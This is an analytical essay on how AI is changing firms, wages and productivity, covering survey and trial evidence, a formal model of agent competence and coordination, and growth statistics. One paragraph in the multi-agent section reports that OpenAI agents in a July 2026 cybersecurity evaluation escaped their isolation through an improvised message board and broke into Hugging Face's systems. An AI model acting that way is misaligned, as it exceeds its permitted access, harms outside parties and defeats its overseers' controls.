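The consultancy McKinsey asked directly about redesign in a survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). Among respondents at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% said their company was scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of all respondents who credited AI with any increase in their company's operating earnings stayed at 37%. Wider use has therefore not yet led a larger share of respondents to report higher earnings, but because the percentages describe different groups, they don't prove that agents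 in large companies had no effect.

About 6% of respondents were "high performers", who attributed at least 5% of earnings to AI and called its value significant. Nearly three quarters of these 92 people said their company had fundamentally redesigned workflows, compared with a quarter of the 1,429 others who used AI. The table shows these shares as approximate numbers of people.

| Company redesigned its workflows | High performers | Others | High performers as a share of the row |
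|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 68 | 357 | 16% |
| No | 24 | 1,072 | 2% |

High performance was about seven times as common among companies that had redesigned their roles and processes. But 84% of the respondents who reported a redesign did not report large gains. Some of these companies may have started recently, and the survey does not show how thorough the redesigns were.

McKinsey sells advice on this kind of transformation, and Tinkoff and Van der Veken help to lead its AI business. The firm therefore benefits from reporting that most companies gain little from AI and that the few successful ones have redesigned their work. That doesn't make the answers false, but respondents themselves estimated how much of their company's earnings came from AI, and a manager who has led an expensive redesign has a reason to credit it with success.

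Good management could also produce this pattern, even if redesign had no benefit. Suppose there are 100 well-run firms and 100 badly run ones. AI raises earnings by 10% in the well-run firms and by 2% in the others, whether or not they redesign. If 60 of the well-run firms and 20 of the badly run ones redesign, the average gain is 8% among firms that redesigned and 4.7% among the rest. A survey of these firms would show a correlation between redesign and higher gains, even though redesign had no effect.

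The manufacturing records show how much this kind of selection matters. In the simplest comparison, plants with more AI produced more value. Once McElheran and colleagues adjusted for size and industry, the advantage was too small to distinguish from zero. When they also adjusted for management, equipment and other differences, plants with more AI produced less value. McKinsey's comparison makes no such adjustments. A year earlier, its high performers made up the same share of respondents, but their redesign rate was only 55%. If they are mostly the same companies, some of them succeeded first and redesigned later.

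### Firms built around AI

A new firm can organise itself around AI from the start. In *AI-Native Firms*, Kim and Koning (2026) compared startups that did this with others of the same age and industry. The AI-native startups had 25% fewer employees. Engineers made up a 13% larger share of their staff, while the shares of managers and entry-level workers were each about 15% smaller. If managers were 20% of the staff at an ordinary startup, they would be about 17% at an AI-native one. The AI-native startups also had flatter hierarchies, by half a level of seniority.

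The 25% gap comes from a sample of nearly 2,900 startups that went through Y Combinator, a programme that funds and trains founders. HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?* reports that AI firms were only 12% smaller in a broader sample of venture-backed companies. Investors valued AI firms about as highly as the others. If valuations were equal, AI firms' value per employee would be a third higher in the first sample and about 14% higher in the second.

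A valuation reflects what investors will pay for a share of future profits, not what a firm produces now. Investors enthusiastic about AI may pay more for any company with AI in its product. The firms also hire differently, tending to recruit senior people who attended elite universities and live in Silicon Valley, according to The Next Web's *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors and more elites, Harvard study finds*. A small team of experienced engineers might be valued more highly per employee even without AI.

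Kim and Koning also attribute much of the difference to AI inside the product. A company that sells software that answers legal questions doesn't need many lawyers to answer them, but its accounts department may work like any other company's. Smaller teams are therefore only partial evidence of redesigned work. The comparison is between startups, so it can't show whether firms built around AI outperform established competitors.

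UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Generative AI is changing how startups scale* describes research which found that people are founding more startups, that each startup needs fewer workers, and that overall employment has not changed.

### Customer service at Alibaba and Klarna

Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, changed the job of customer-service worker. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes an August 2024 trial with 647 randomly selected workers. For two weeks, they all answered every customer chat themselves. For the next 17 days, workers in one group supervised an AI agent as it handled suitable chats, while they answered the rest themselves.

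Alibaba also changed its pay rules so that workers were paid for each suitable chat whether they answered it themselves or supervised the AI, and it counted all chats equally when assessing their workload. Without these rules, workers might have lost income by letting the AI answer, and the trial might have measured their reluctance to use the system instead of its usefulness.

The control group had neither the AI nor the new role. The trial therefore measured their combined effect, but not how much of it came from supervision. To find that out, Alibaba would have needed a third group in which the AI answered customers alone. The company began extending the system to all workers the day after the trial ended, but this is not evidence of success, because managers may have acted on results they saw during the trial or on a plan they had already made.

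The Swedish payments company Klarna made headlines for replacing many employees with chatbots and then had to hire people back because the quality was poor, according to a footnote by McElheran and colleagues. They cite press coverage and give no figures for staff, complaints or the share of chats that the AI continued to handle.

Without such figures, the reason for a reversal is unclear. Suppose a chatbot can deal with 80 of every 100 customers, but the company keeps only enough staff for 10. The other 10 get bad service, and the company has to hire again. That corrects a staffing mistake, and the chatbot may still be doing 80% of the work. If the chatbot could deal with only 30 of every 100, the rehiring would reflect a failure of the technology. In both cases the company should have measured quality before it let people go.

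### How to check a company's claim

A company that has redesigned its work should be able to name the tasks that moved. Alibaba can specify which chats went to the AI and which stayed with people. An announcement that a firm is "AI-first", or that every employee has a licence, doesn't show which tasks moved. The company should also be able to say who now makes the final decision on a refund, a loan or a piece of code. If the same manager still makes every decision, the redesign has left a likely bottleneck in place.

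The next check is whether the company measured output and quality before and after the change, ideally against a group that had not yet changed. Output should be something a customer receives, such as a solved problem, rather than the number of chats closed. A chatbot that closes a chat without solving the problem raises that number, but the customer has to come back. The accounts should also cover the whole company, because costs can shift between departments. Gains can also appear elsewhere in the company. McElheran and colleagues found that AI at one plant could raise productivity at the firm's other plants, so a loss in one place may accompany a gain in another.

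Layoffs are weak evidence of redesign. If a firm dismisses 20% of its staff after its sales fall by 20%, output per employee has not changed, and the fall in sales is enough to explain the cuts even if the firm credits AI. Other possible causes include earlier overhiring, outsourcing and pressure from investors. AI is a more convincing cause if it was already doing the work when the jobs were cut, if output and quality held up afterwards, and if the firm did not bring in contractors to do the same work.

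Announcements about future cuts deserve even less weight. In 2025, 32% of McKinsey's respondents at companies using AI expected it to reduce their workforce within a year. A year later, only 14% reported that it had, while 39% expected a reduction in the coming year.

### How much of the gap redesign has closed

The startup trial is the best evidence that some of the gap between what AI can do and what firms produce with it is organisational. The two groups had the same models, and one got more done because it knew more about where to use them. We don't know how much of the gap this closed, because nobody has measured what the startups could have achieved by finding every worthwhile use.

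None of this evidence shows how much of the gap an established company would close by redesigning the whole firm. The Procter & Gamble experiment lasted a day, the manufacturing records concern older technology, and McKinsey's survey can't separate the effects of redesign from those of good management. Most of the evidence also predates Astra by months or years. A more capable model might make redesign more valuable, or it might do so much of the work unaided that redesign matters less.

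A bank with several hundred similar branches could test more reliably whether redesigning roles and procedures improves the results of using AI. It could give every branch the same AI, let a random half change their roles and procedures, and compare costs, errors and customer complaints for a year or two. Until someone runs such a trial, a company's claim that old procedures caused its disappointing results is plausible but untested.

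## How the ability of AI agents to work together changes firms

Besides giving its employees better tools, a firm that reorganises around AI can run hundreds of copies of a model as a workforce, with or without people. How useful the copies are depends partly on how well they work together, which a test of a single agent does not measure. Imas, Koh and Legg, who work at Google DeepMind but write in their own names, build an economic theory around this gap in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026). They argue that organisations matter more than single agents because organisations are what compete in markets. An AI that is better than the average person can still lose to a well-chosen group of people.

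### Competence and coordination

In this theory, every worker, human or AI, has two kinds of ability. Competence is skill at particular tasks, such as coding or writing, and it raises a firm's output by the same proportion whatever the firm's size. Coordination is skill at working with others, and it determines how output changes as the firm grows. The economist Ronald Coase asked why one giant firm doesn't employ everyone. The theory's answer is that people can attend to only so many colleagues, lose information when they pass work on, and have aims of their own.

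Imas and colleagues illustrate the theory with an economy of 14 people.

| Role | Number | Coding skill | Writing skill | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | 6 | 9 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Writer | 6 | 1 | 9 | 0.75 |
| Coordinator | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |

Every product needs both code and writing. A firm's competence L is the harmonic mean of its workers' average coding skill C and average writing skill W:

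L = 2 / (1/C + 1/W)

The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of the two numbers, so one weak skill keeps the whole firm's competence low, much as in O-ring production. A coder who scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing has a competence of 2 / (1/9 + 1/1), or 1.8, when working alone. If the coder joins a writer with the reverse scores, they average 5 at both tasks and have a competence of 5.

In a firm of m workers with average coordination z, each worker produces:

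output per worker = L × e^(φm/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(z−1)

The middle factor is the gain from dividing work, which rises quickly in small firms and then levels off. Its strength, φ, is 1.75 in the example. The last factor is the cost of keeping up with more colleagues. If z is below 1, output per worker peaks at one particular size:

best size = φ / (1 − z) − 1

For coders and writers, this is 1.75 / 0.25 − 1, or 6. Two balanced firms of six produce 165.3 units in total, while the same twelve people would produce 158.9 in a single firm.

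The formula for the best firm size does not include competence, so a more skilled workforce produces more in firms of the same size. Better coordination, measured by z, raises the best size from 34 workers when z is 0.95 to 174 when it is 0.99. Once z exceeds 1, output per worker keeps rising as the firm grows, so there is no best size. Imas and colleagues call AI above this threshold "supercooperative".

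### Why a human team can beat a better-than-average AI

The two coordinators are poor at both coding and writing, and would come last in a test of individuals, with a competence of 1. But when they join, the specialists can form two teams of seven, each with three coders, three writers and a coordinator. Total output then rises from 165.3 to 182.0, a gain of more than 8 units per coordinator.

Suppose an AI has exactly the average individual competence of the 14 people, 1.69, and their average coordination, 0.78. In a firm of seven copies, each copy produces 4.9 units, while each member of a human team of seven produces 13.0. The two groups coordinate equally well, so the whole difference comes from competence, which is 4.43 for the team and 1.69 for the copies. An AI with a competence of 3 would outscore each of the 14 people, none of whom exceeds 1.8, but its copies would still produce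 about a third less per worker than the team. The team has an advantage because people with different strengths cover for each other's weaknesses, which identical copies can't do. Imas and colleagues call this advantage "mosaic intelligence".

They use "minimal AGI" for an AI that at least matches the average person in both competence and coordination, but does not outperform the best person at every task or cross the coordination threshold. This is a low bar for skill, since the AI just described scores 1.69 at coding, where a coder scores 9. Morris and colleagues compare AI with people who have the relevant skill, so they would not rate this AI Competent at coding or writing. However, their grid does not separately require an AI to work in a group.

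### Wages, jobs and firm size in four regimes

To study wages, Imas and colleagues add two markets. In the deep market, buyers will take almost any quantity at a price of 0.3. In the niche market, the price falls to zero once firms sell 200 units. Running a copy of the AI costs 1, and a person who stays out of work gets the equivalent of 0.25. Firms compete until none makes a profit. The table shows one calculated example of each regime.

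| | People only | Minimal AGI | Supercompetent AI | Supercooperative AI | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's skill at each task | | 1.69 | 12 | 1.69 | 12 |
| AI's coordination | | 0.78 | 0.78 | 1.60 | 1.05 |
| Specialist's wage | 4.15 | 2.90 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Coordinator's wage | 2.41 | 1.30 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Specialists in work | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Coordinators in work | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.97 | 0 |
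| AI firm in the deep market | | 7 copies | 7 copies | One giant firm | One giant firm |

Minimal AGI lowers wages by 30% for specialists and 46% for coordinators, but nobody loses a job. Wages fall because AI lowers the price of what human teams make. A human team of seven produces 91 units, which sell for 27.3 at the old price of 0.3. That is just enough to pay six specialists 4.15 each and a coordinator 2.41. The AI can produce a unit for about 0.20, and competition pushes the price down to that level. The same 91 units then sell for only 18.4, so the team has a third less to share. Its members stay because even the lower wage is far above the 0.25 they would get by leaving. Some specialists earn even more by joining AI firms.

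Supercompetent AI surpasses every person at both tasks but coordinates no better than before, and AI firms still have only seven copies. Each copy now produces 35.2 units. A specialist in a balanced human team produces 13.8, or 39% as much, and stays employed by accepting a wage of 0.39, compared with a cost of 1 for a copy. Coordinators now earn more than specialists because they help highly productive copies work together.

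Supercooperative AI is no better at coding or writing than the minimal AGI in the table, yet specialists earn only a seventh as much under it. The drop in earnings comes entirely from scale, as one giant AI firm serves the deep market at a unit cost that approaches zero. Human specialists keep their jobs in the niche market, which is too small for a giant firm to use its full advantage. About half of the coordinators lose their jobs because the AI can coordinate itself.

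In this theory, superintelligence combines both advantages. Specialists earn barely more than they would by not working, and both coordinators are unemployed. Imas and colleagues stress that this describes AI only just past the threshold, and they do not work out what happens to jobs if it improves further. The superintelligent AI in the table coordinates less well than the supercooperative one, so the columns are not successive stages of AI development.

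Wages need not fall steadily as AI improves. In a separate example, AI progress first makes firms larger, which raises the pay of human coordinators because larger firms need coordination more. Further progress then lowers their pay. If the firms had not changed, coordinators' pay would have fallen throughout. A forecast based only on which tasks AI can do would therefore miss the temporary rise.

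### Gradual and sudden replacement

Jobs disappear more easily if people have better alternatives to working. Imas and colleagues therefore raise the value of staying out of work from 0.25 to 1, which equals the cost of a copy, and follow two paths.

In one scenario, AI coordinates well, at 0.96, and its task skill slowly improves. A mixed firm in the niche market employs 4.58 specialists when the AI's skill is 3, 2.39 when it is 3.15, and none from about 3.30. The firm employs specialists for skill the AI lacks, so it needs fewer of them as the AI improves. Their wage stays at 1 throughout, so the job losses could not be predicted from wage data.

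On the other path, AI's skill stays at 4 while its coordination improves. When its coordination is 0.85, the twelve specialists work in human-only firms, where each produces 13.8 units. By the paper's formula, an AI copy produces 13.7 units at that level and 14.1 at 0.86. Since a person and a copy both cost 1, AI firms become cheaper per unit between those two values. All twelve specialists then lose their jobs, although output per copy has risen by only about 2.5%.

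Whether AI replaces people gradually or suddenly depends on whether it is worthwhile for firms to mix the two. If their strengths complement each other, a firm can adjust the mix a little at a time. If a mixed firm does worse than one with only people or only AI, people and AI work in separate firms, and the cheaper kind suddenly replaces the other. As AI agents get better at working together, the same economy can move from gradual to sudden replacement.

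"Sudden" here means within a small change in ability, because the theory does not model time. The twelve specialists also all become uncompetitive at once because they are equally productive. In a real industry, AI would overtake the weakest firms first, and contracts, customers' habits and the time needed to build new firms would spread the change out further. It could still be faster than the change inside mixed firms, because an established firm cannot protect its staff from a new competitor by adopting AI cautiously.

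### How well present agents work together

Imas and colleagues believe today's AI has high but uneven competence and poor coordination. They cite a 2025 study by Cemri and colleagues, *Why do multi-agent LLM systems fail?*, in which teams of AI agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks. According to *ToMAS* (2026), which proposes a test of how well agents track what other agents know, that study examined 1,642 logs from seven systems and identified 14 kinds of failure. Most resulted from faulty specifications or coordination rather than weak models.

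A high failure rate doesn't by itself show that teamwork is the problem, because a single agent might have failed at the same tasks. The person who set up the team may also be responsible for a faulty specification. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues' conclusion that better models will not be enough, and that good design "requires organizational understanding". If they are right, bad management causes some of the failures that seem to show a lack of ability in AI agents, as it often does with people.

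Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made the comparison with a single agent. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure on six benchmarks, with the same instructions, tools and total computing budget for a team as for one agent. The results depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Team structure | Change from a single agent |
|---|---|---|
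| Financial analysis | A central agent directs the others | +80.8% |
| Searching the web | Agents communicate as equals | +9.2% |
| Step-by-step planning in a game | All team structures tested | −39% to −70% |

Financial analysis divides into parts that agents can do separately. In planning, each step depends on earlier ones, so an agent needs to know everything that has happened, and short messages between agents leave much of it out. Agents working independently also amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times when a central agent checked the work. Imas and colleagues cite the losses in planning and the amplified errors, but not the large gain in financial analysis, so they make present agents look worse at teamwork than the study's full results do.

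Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to hurt performance when a single agent already succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. Newer models pass that level on many benchmarks, which suggests that teams will help them less there. But the statistical model behind this finding explains only about 37% of the variation in results. The total computing budget was also fixed, so each agent in a larger team had less computing power, whereas a firm that adds a copy normally pays for more. The experiments therefore show whether to divide a given budget among several agents, not how output grows as a firm adds copies.

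In September 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that the output of a group of agents grows in proportion to its size raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, according to Imas and colleagues. Ten times as many agents would then produce only 3.0 to 4.8 times as much. In the example economy, the output of a very large firm grows with its size to the power z, so Ord's range can be used for the AI's value of z. The best AI firm would then have between two and five copies. The exact sizes depend on the invented value of φ, but any power below 1 means that large groups waste much of their effort.

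Ord also found that adding agents gave roughly half the gain of letting one agent reason for longer. In a later comment, he guessed that a single agent's advantage may shrink on very long problems. GPT-5.6 Sol can process about a million tokens at once, and beyond that it has to condense its earlier work. Groups can also finish sooner, as Imas and colleagues note, an advantage that Ord's estimate leaves out. A bank whose payment system is down may find it worthwhile to pay for a hundred agents that find the fault in an hour, even if one agent could find it more cheaply by the end of the week.

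Newer experiments help to explain why identical agents add so little. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had up to 30 agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own. They converted the correlation ρ between the answers of N agents into an equivalent number of independent answers:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

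On difficult arithmetic problems, the correlation between agents (ρ) was about 0.57 after they debated, so 30 agents were equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and a million would have been equivalent to less than 1.8. On hard multiple-choice questions, 30 agents gave no more variety than one. Agents that saw irrelevant answers from other problems improved at arithmetic about as much as agents that debated, so most of the benefit came from reconsidering their answers. Of the remedies tested, only mixing different models raised the limit on the equivalent number of independent agents.

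The models were mostly small and freely available, and every agent in the experiment did the same work, whereas firms usually divide work up. Agreement is also not a problem when the answer is right. The result is therefore good evidence against using many copies of a model as independent judges, but weaker evidence about a firm in which one copy writes code and another tests it.

Agents can also act together in large numbers without doing what anyone wants. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another improvised a message board and exchanged 70,000 messages. About 700 of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Imas and colleagues count this as poor coordination, because the agents shared false beliefs about how the evaluation graded them and neglected their assigned tasks.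 But the 700 agents showed some ability to cooperate by joining an operation that nobody organised. A single score for coordination combines this ability with how closely agents stick to their assigned tasks.

Better rules might help AI agents work together without a better model. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes a system in which agents bid for the chance to act, gain or lose virtual money according to their contributions, and gradually specialise. The researchers used it for tasks including mathematics, finance and hardware design. If such rules work widely, how well agents coordinate depends partly on how they are organised, just as a model's benchmark score depends partly on the harness.

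Researchers still know little about how often poor communication between agents causes failure. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies how agents misunderstand each other, but it examines only discussions that ended in a wrong answer. The same misunderstandings may be common in discussions that reach the right answer. Experience at the leading laboratories suggests that teamwork between agents has so far contributed little. Imas and colleagues cite an interview in which Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, credits it with less than 10% of recent breakthroughs. He says agents trained to work in groups easily settle into working alone.

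### Which conclusions depend on the assumptions

Imas and colleagues say repeatedly that their scenarios follow from assumptions and are not forecasts. Some of the conclusions change when the assumptions do.

The human team's advantage comes from the harmonic mean. With an ordinary average, a coder's competence would be 5, and the average individual and the team would both score 4.43, so an AI equal to the average person would match the team. The harmonic mean is reasonable for a product that is useless without good instructions, but less so for one that customers would buy despite a poor manual. The formula also understates the team's advantage by treating everyone as dividing their time equally between coding and writing. If coders only coded and writers only wrote, a balanced team would have about five times the competence of the average AI instead of three.

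That competence leaves firm size unchanged is also an assumption. A model that becomes better at writing will probably write clearer instructions for its colleagues, so one improvement could raise both competence and the ability to work together. The prediction of a giant firm doesn't depend on the exact formula, but it requires output per worker to keep rising however large the firm becomes, and computing power to stay equally cheap. Imas and colleagues say regulation, competition between AI suppliers, limited capacity and rigid contracts would probably prevent such a firm.

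The result for minimal AGI depends heavily on the copies being identical. Suppose firms could instead rent two models at the same price, one with a coder's skills and one with a writer's, both with a coordination of 0.78. A balanced firm of these models would produce 14.7 units per copy, more than the human team. The price of a unit would fall to about 0.07, and a specialist in a balanced human team would earn about 0.94 instead of 2.90. Different models already have different strengths, and Bertalanič and Fortuna's results suggest that combining them helps. Mosaic intelligence may therefore protect human wages less than the example implies.

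Wages fall in the example because of competition. If one company controlled the AI and charged 1.4 per copy instead of 1, the price of a unit would fall only to 0.28, and the human team's 91 units would sell for 25.8 instead of 18.4. The AI's owner would keep some of the gain that goes to customers in the example. In the theory, even the giant firm makes no profit, because a rival could offer to replace the entire industry at any moment. A real company that supplied a whole market would be much harder to displace.

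In a Substack note about the paper, Imas predicts that AI will probably affect wages before it affects employment or market structure. This depends on people's alternatives. Under supercompetent AI, specialists keep their jobs only by accepting a pay cut of about 90%, and they would all leave if they could get 1, in the model's units, by not working. In another of the paper's examples, where people do have that option, improving AI puts all the highly skilled workers out of work, while coordinators remain at a ratio of one to about 78 AI copies. Employers might also dismiss people sooner if they are reluctant to cut wages or the law prevents them from doing so.

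The theory compares economies that have already adjusted, so it doesn't predict how long adjustment takes. Imas and colleagues point out that it fits present conditions, which include capable models, small AI-native startups and modest effects on the labour market. It can explain the small firms. If AI with a coordination of 0.6 replaces half the workers in a six-person firm, average coordination drops from 0.75 to 0.675 and the best size falls to about four, of whom two are people. But the fit is weak evidence for the theory, because slow diffusion and missing skills would also produce modest effects, and startups whose product does much of the work need fewer staff anyway.

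### What to measure

An assessor can estimate how well agents coordinate by giving the same large project to one copy of a model, then to 2, 4, 8 and more, with the same computing power for each copy. If eight copies complete three times as much acceptable work as one, the exponent is log 3 / log 8, or about 0.53. Imas and colleagues recommend such tests alongside tests of single agents. The assessor should report the exponent separately for each range of sizes, because a group that works well with eight members may gain nothing from the next fifty. The report should also include the time taken and the rules under which the agents worked.

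Human teams should attempt the same projects, because the 0.78 for people in the example is invented and nobody can yet say whether Ord's 0.48 to 0.68 is worse than human teamwork. The projects should also vary in how easily they can be divided, since Kim and colleagues found both large gains and large losses with the same methods. Tests of teams that combine different models would show how much of the problem comes from using identical copies.

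An AI's ability to work with copies of itself and its ability to work with people need separate scores, although the theory uses one number for both. An AI might exchange files perfectly with its copies and still fail to notice that a client is unhappy. The score with people matters more for a claim of AGI under an ability definition, because a system that could join almost any office and do the job would have the required ability even if a thousand copies of it worked badly together. The score with copies matters more for predicting whether AI-only firms will appear.

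Company records can show whether AI agents have begun to change firms. Imas and colleagues suggest comparing what firms spend on staff with what they spend on running AI, and counting AI agents as part of a firm's size. Otherwise, a company with 20 employees and 2,000 agents would be classed as small. They also want records that follow workers from one employer to another. If people lose jobs mainly because their own firms use more AI, AI is probably replacing workers gradually. If their firms close after losing customers to companies with almost no employees, a small further improvement in AI could affect many more jobs.

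## Reading wages, productivity and growth

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, would judge whether AGI has arrived by looking at the economy instead of at AI systems. In a February 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Satya Nadella*), he called companies' own announcements of AGI "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and said the real benchmark was "the world growing at 10%". Later that year he narrowed the benchmark to growth in the developed world, according to GeekWire (2025).

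Nadella's main reason is that suppliers can build computing capacity long before customers find a use for it, so neither spending nor technical progress proves that AI is valuable. He argues that if AI resembles the Industrial Revolution, the industries that use it will gain the most, and their higher productivity will raise growth. He also thinks technology companies need such broad gains to earn "social permission" for their investments. Nadella had a commercial reason to prefer a demanding test for AGI, because under the contract then in force Microsoft stood to lose some rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI declared AGI.

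Nadella's growth criterion is imprecise, since he mentioned 10%, 7% and an inflation-adjusted 5% in quick succession in the interview with Patel. Whether the figure is adjusted for inflation matters when prices rise quickly. In the second quarter of 2026, US business output grew at an annual rate of 1.6% and its prices at 7.4%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Output in current dollars therefore grew at about 9%, nearly enough to meet a 10% criterion that ignored inflation.

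Nadella also suggested that growth may have peaked at 10% during the Industrial Revolution, to which he compares AI. Economic historians put British growth in that period at no more than about 3% a year, which would not have met his criterion. A country can also reach 10% growth without AGI. China grew at about that rate for three decades, largely by building factories and adopting existing technology from elsewhere. Rich countries have much less to copy, so several years of 10% growth across all of them would be hard to explain without some extraordinary new technology.

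### How much growth partial automation would bring

A simple calculation shows what the criterion could miss. Suppose an economy's output Y is the harmonic mean of its tasks, the average that Imas and colleagues used for the skills in a firm:

Y = 1 / (s₁/x₁ + s₂/x₂ + … + sₙ/xₙ)

Here xᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done and sᵢ is the task's share of all work. Every xᵢ starts at 1, so output is 1. If AI then makes a share s of the work free and unlimited, the terms for those tasks fall to zero and output rises to 1 / (1 − s), the limit set by the remaining tasks.

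| Share of work AI makes free | Output rises by a factor of | Growth a year if this takes 10 years | Growth a year if it takes 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 2.3% | 1.1% |
| 40% | 1.67 | 5.2% | 2.6% |
| 60% | 2.50 | 9.6% | 4.7% |
| 80% | 5.00 | 17.5% | 8.4% |

A system that did 40% of all work at no cost would be one of the most important inventions in living memory, but it would fail Nadella's test of 10% annual growth. To produce that growth by itself, AI would have to take on 61% of work within ten years or 85% within twenty. If the economy would have grown by 2% a year anyway, the required shares would fall to 53% and 78%.

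These figures assume that the other inputs and the speed of research stay the same. In particular, they assume that people do no more of the remaining 60% of tasks than before, as if everyone whose work AI took over had retired. If those workers all moved to the remaining tasks and did them equally well, each task would get 1/0.6 times as much labour and output would rise by a factor of 1/0.6², or 2.78. That is growth of 10.8% a year over ten years, just enough to pass. The actual result would probably fall between these cases, because many workers couldn't change occupations quickly, such as a paralegal retraining as a nurse.

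Using the harmonic mean also means guessing how easily the economy can substitute one task for another, because it corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. If the elasticity were 0.25, the value Demirer and colleagues estimated for successive stages of software production, free and unlimited AI in 40% of tasks would raise output by only 19%, or 1.7% a year over ten years. If it were 1 or more, the remaining tasks would not cap output.

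Official statistics would miss part of the gain. Someone who gets free advice from a chatbot instead of paying a lawyer $300 is better off, but gross domestic product (GDP) may fall by $300 because nobody paid for the advice.

### Restrepo's opposing case

The calculation holds the automated share fixed. In *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025), the share rises until nothing essential is left to people, which removes the ceiling. Restrepo, an economist at Yale, defines AGI as knowing how to turn computing power into every kind of useful work. People or computers can do any task ω:

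X(ω) = L(ω) + Q(ω) / α(ω)

X is the work done on a task, L is human labour and Q is the computing power used on it. For physical tasks, Q also includes machines and energy. α is the computing power needed to replace one unit of human work. AGI exists once α is finite for every task. Restrepo also assumes that total computing power grows without limit.

He distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to grow indefinitely, from supplementary work, which doesn't have to. Energy production and logistics are probably bottlenecks, while live entertainment may be supplementary. As computers do more of some bottleneck tasks, the others become scarce and valuable, until they are worth automating too. People may keep some supplementary work, but it can't limit growth.

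From then on, total output is the sum of what computing power and labour each produce. Suppose there are 100 workers, replacing each worker takes 10 units of computing power, and each unit of computing power produces one unit of output.

| Computing power | Total output | Wage per worker | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 10 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 11,000 | 10 | 9% |
| 100,000 | 101,000 | 10 | 1% |

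If computing power grows by 30% a year, output grows by 15% in the first row and by almost 30% in the last. The wage stays the same, because no employer will pay more for a person than for the computing power that would replace her. Labour's share of income falls towards zero, even though nobody's pay is cut. When computers also do scientific research, output grows faster than computing power, but Restrepo finds that growth stays finite.

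Restrepo's model and the ceiling of 1 / (1 − s) describe different systems. An AI that does 60% of economically valuable work would satisfy OpenAI's charter, which requires only "most" of it, but not Restrepo's definition, which requires all of it. Nadella's criterion is much better suited to the second kind of system.

Even that kind of AGI could fail the test for years, because Restrepo's AGI makes automation possible but not cheap. He cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ calculations a second and that the economy's computers could together perform about 10²¹ in 2023. If an artificial worker needed as much computing power as a brain, those computers could have run between 1,000 and 100,000 such workers. Capacity has grown since, and an AI may need far less computing power than a brain does, but the software for AGI could still exist while GDP grew at its usual 2%.

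The model makes the strong assumptions that markets are competitive, that computing power never runs into a lasting limit, and that enough of it can replace even the "human touch" of a therapist. Restrepo shows that total wages would end up at least as high as before AGI, since workers could keep producing as they used to. He grants that this argument fails if AI competes with them for land or energy. He discloses that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

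### US productivity and the dispute over AI

Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, should rise well before growth reaches 10%. US productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to preliminary official data reported in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Output grew by 3.7% and hours by only 0.1%.

Expressing one quarter's growth as an annual rate magnifies any temporary fluctuation about fourfold. Over the whole year, productivity rose by 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, the same as the average since 1947. The preliminary productivity figures will probably go up, because the government has since revised GDP growth for the quarter from 3.4% to 4.3%. If the whole revision belongs to the businesses that the productivity data cover, which produce 76%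 of GDP, it would add about 1.2 percentage points to the annualised quarterly rate and 0.3 to the yearly rate.

Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. The increase is hard to attribute to AI because the later period began three years before ChatGPT was released and includes the pandemic, while the earlier one includes a severe financial crisis.

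The same argument took place a year earlier. Productivity grew at a 4.9% rate in the third quarter of 2025, and ColoradoBiz reported that economists saw AI investment boosting output while hiring slowed. The Productivity Institute broke the figure down into a 5.4% rise in output and a 0.5% rise in hours. Productivity growth then fell to 0.8% in the first quarter of 2026. AI models had not become worse in the meantime, so something other than their ability must have caused most of the fall.

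Yearly productivity growth is steadier, but it still ranged from 2.0% to 3.3% for all businesses in the ten quarters to mid-2026. With that much variation, it would be easy to miss a half-point contribution from AI, or to see one that wasn't there. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists many influences on productivity, including investment, how fully firms use their capacity, management and workers' effort. Investment alone can have a large effect. If capital receives 47% of income and capital per hour grows by 3%, the standard calculation attributes 1.4 points of productivity growth to the extra capital, even if nobody's way of working improves.

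Comparing productivity across industries is more informative than looking at the economy-wide figure. Nadella asked for gains across many sectors, but manufacturing productivity rose at a rate of only 0.3% in the third quarter of 2026 and has grown by about 0.5% a year since late 2019. These figures rule out the broad gains he described, at least so far. They don't prove that AI is useless to firms, because those in the middle of reorganising may look less productive than they are, an effect known as the productivity J-curve.

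### Data centres in the growth figures

Building data centres raises GDP before the AI inside them has done any work. The American economy grew at a 4.3% rate in the third quarter of 2026, and Brown attributes the upward revision partly to the AI buildout and software investment (*U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026). Business spending on equipment grew at a 21.8% rate (Khaleej Times, *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October*, 2026).

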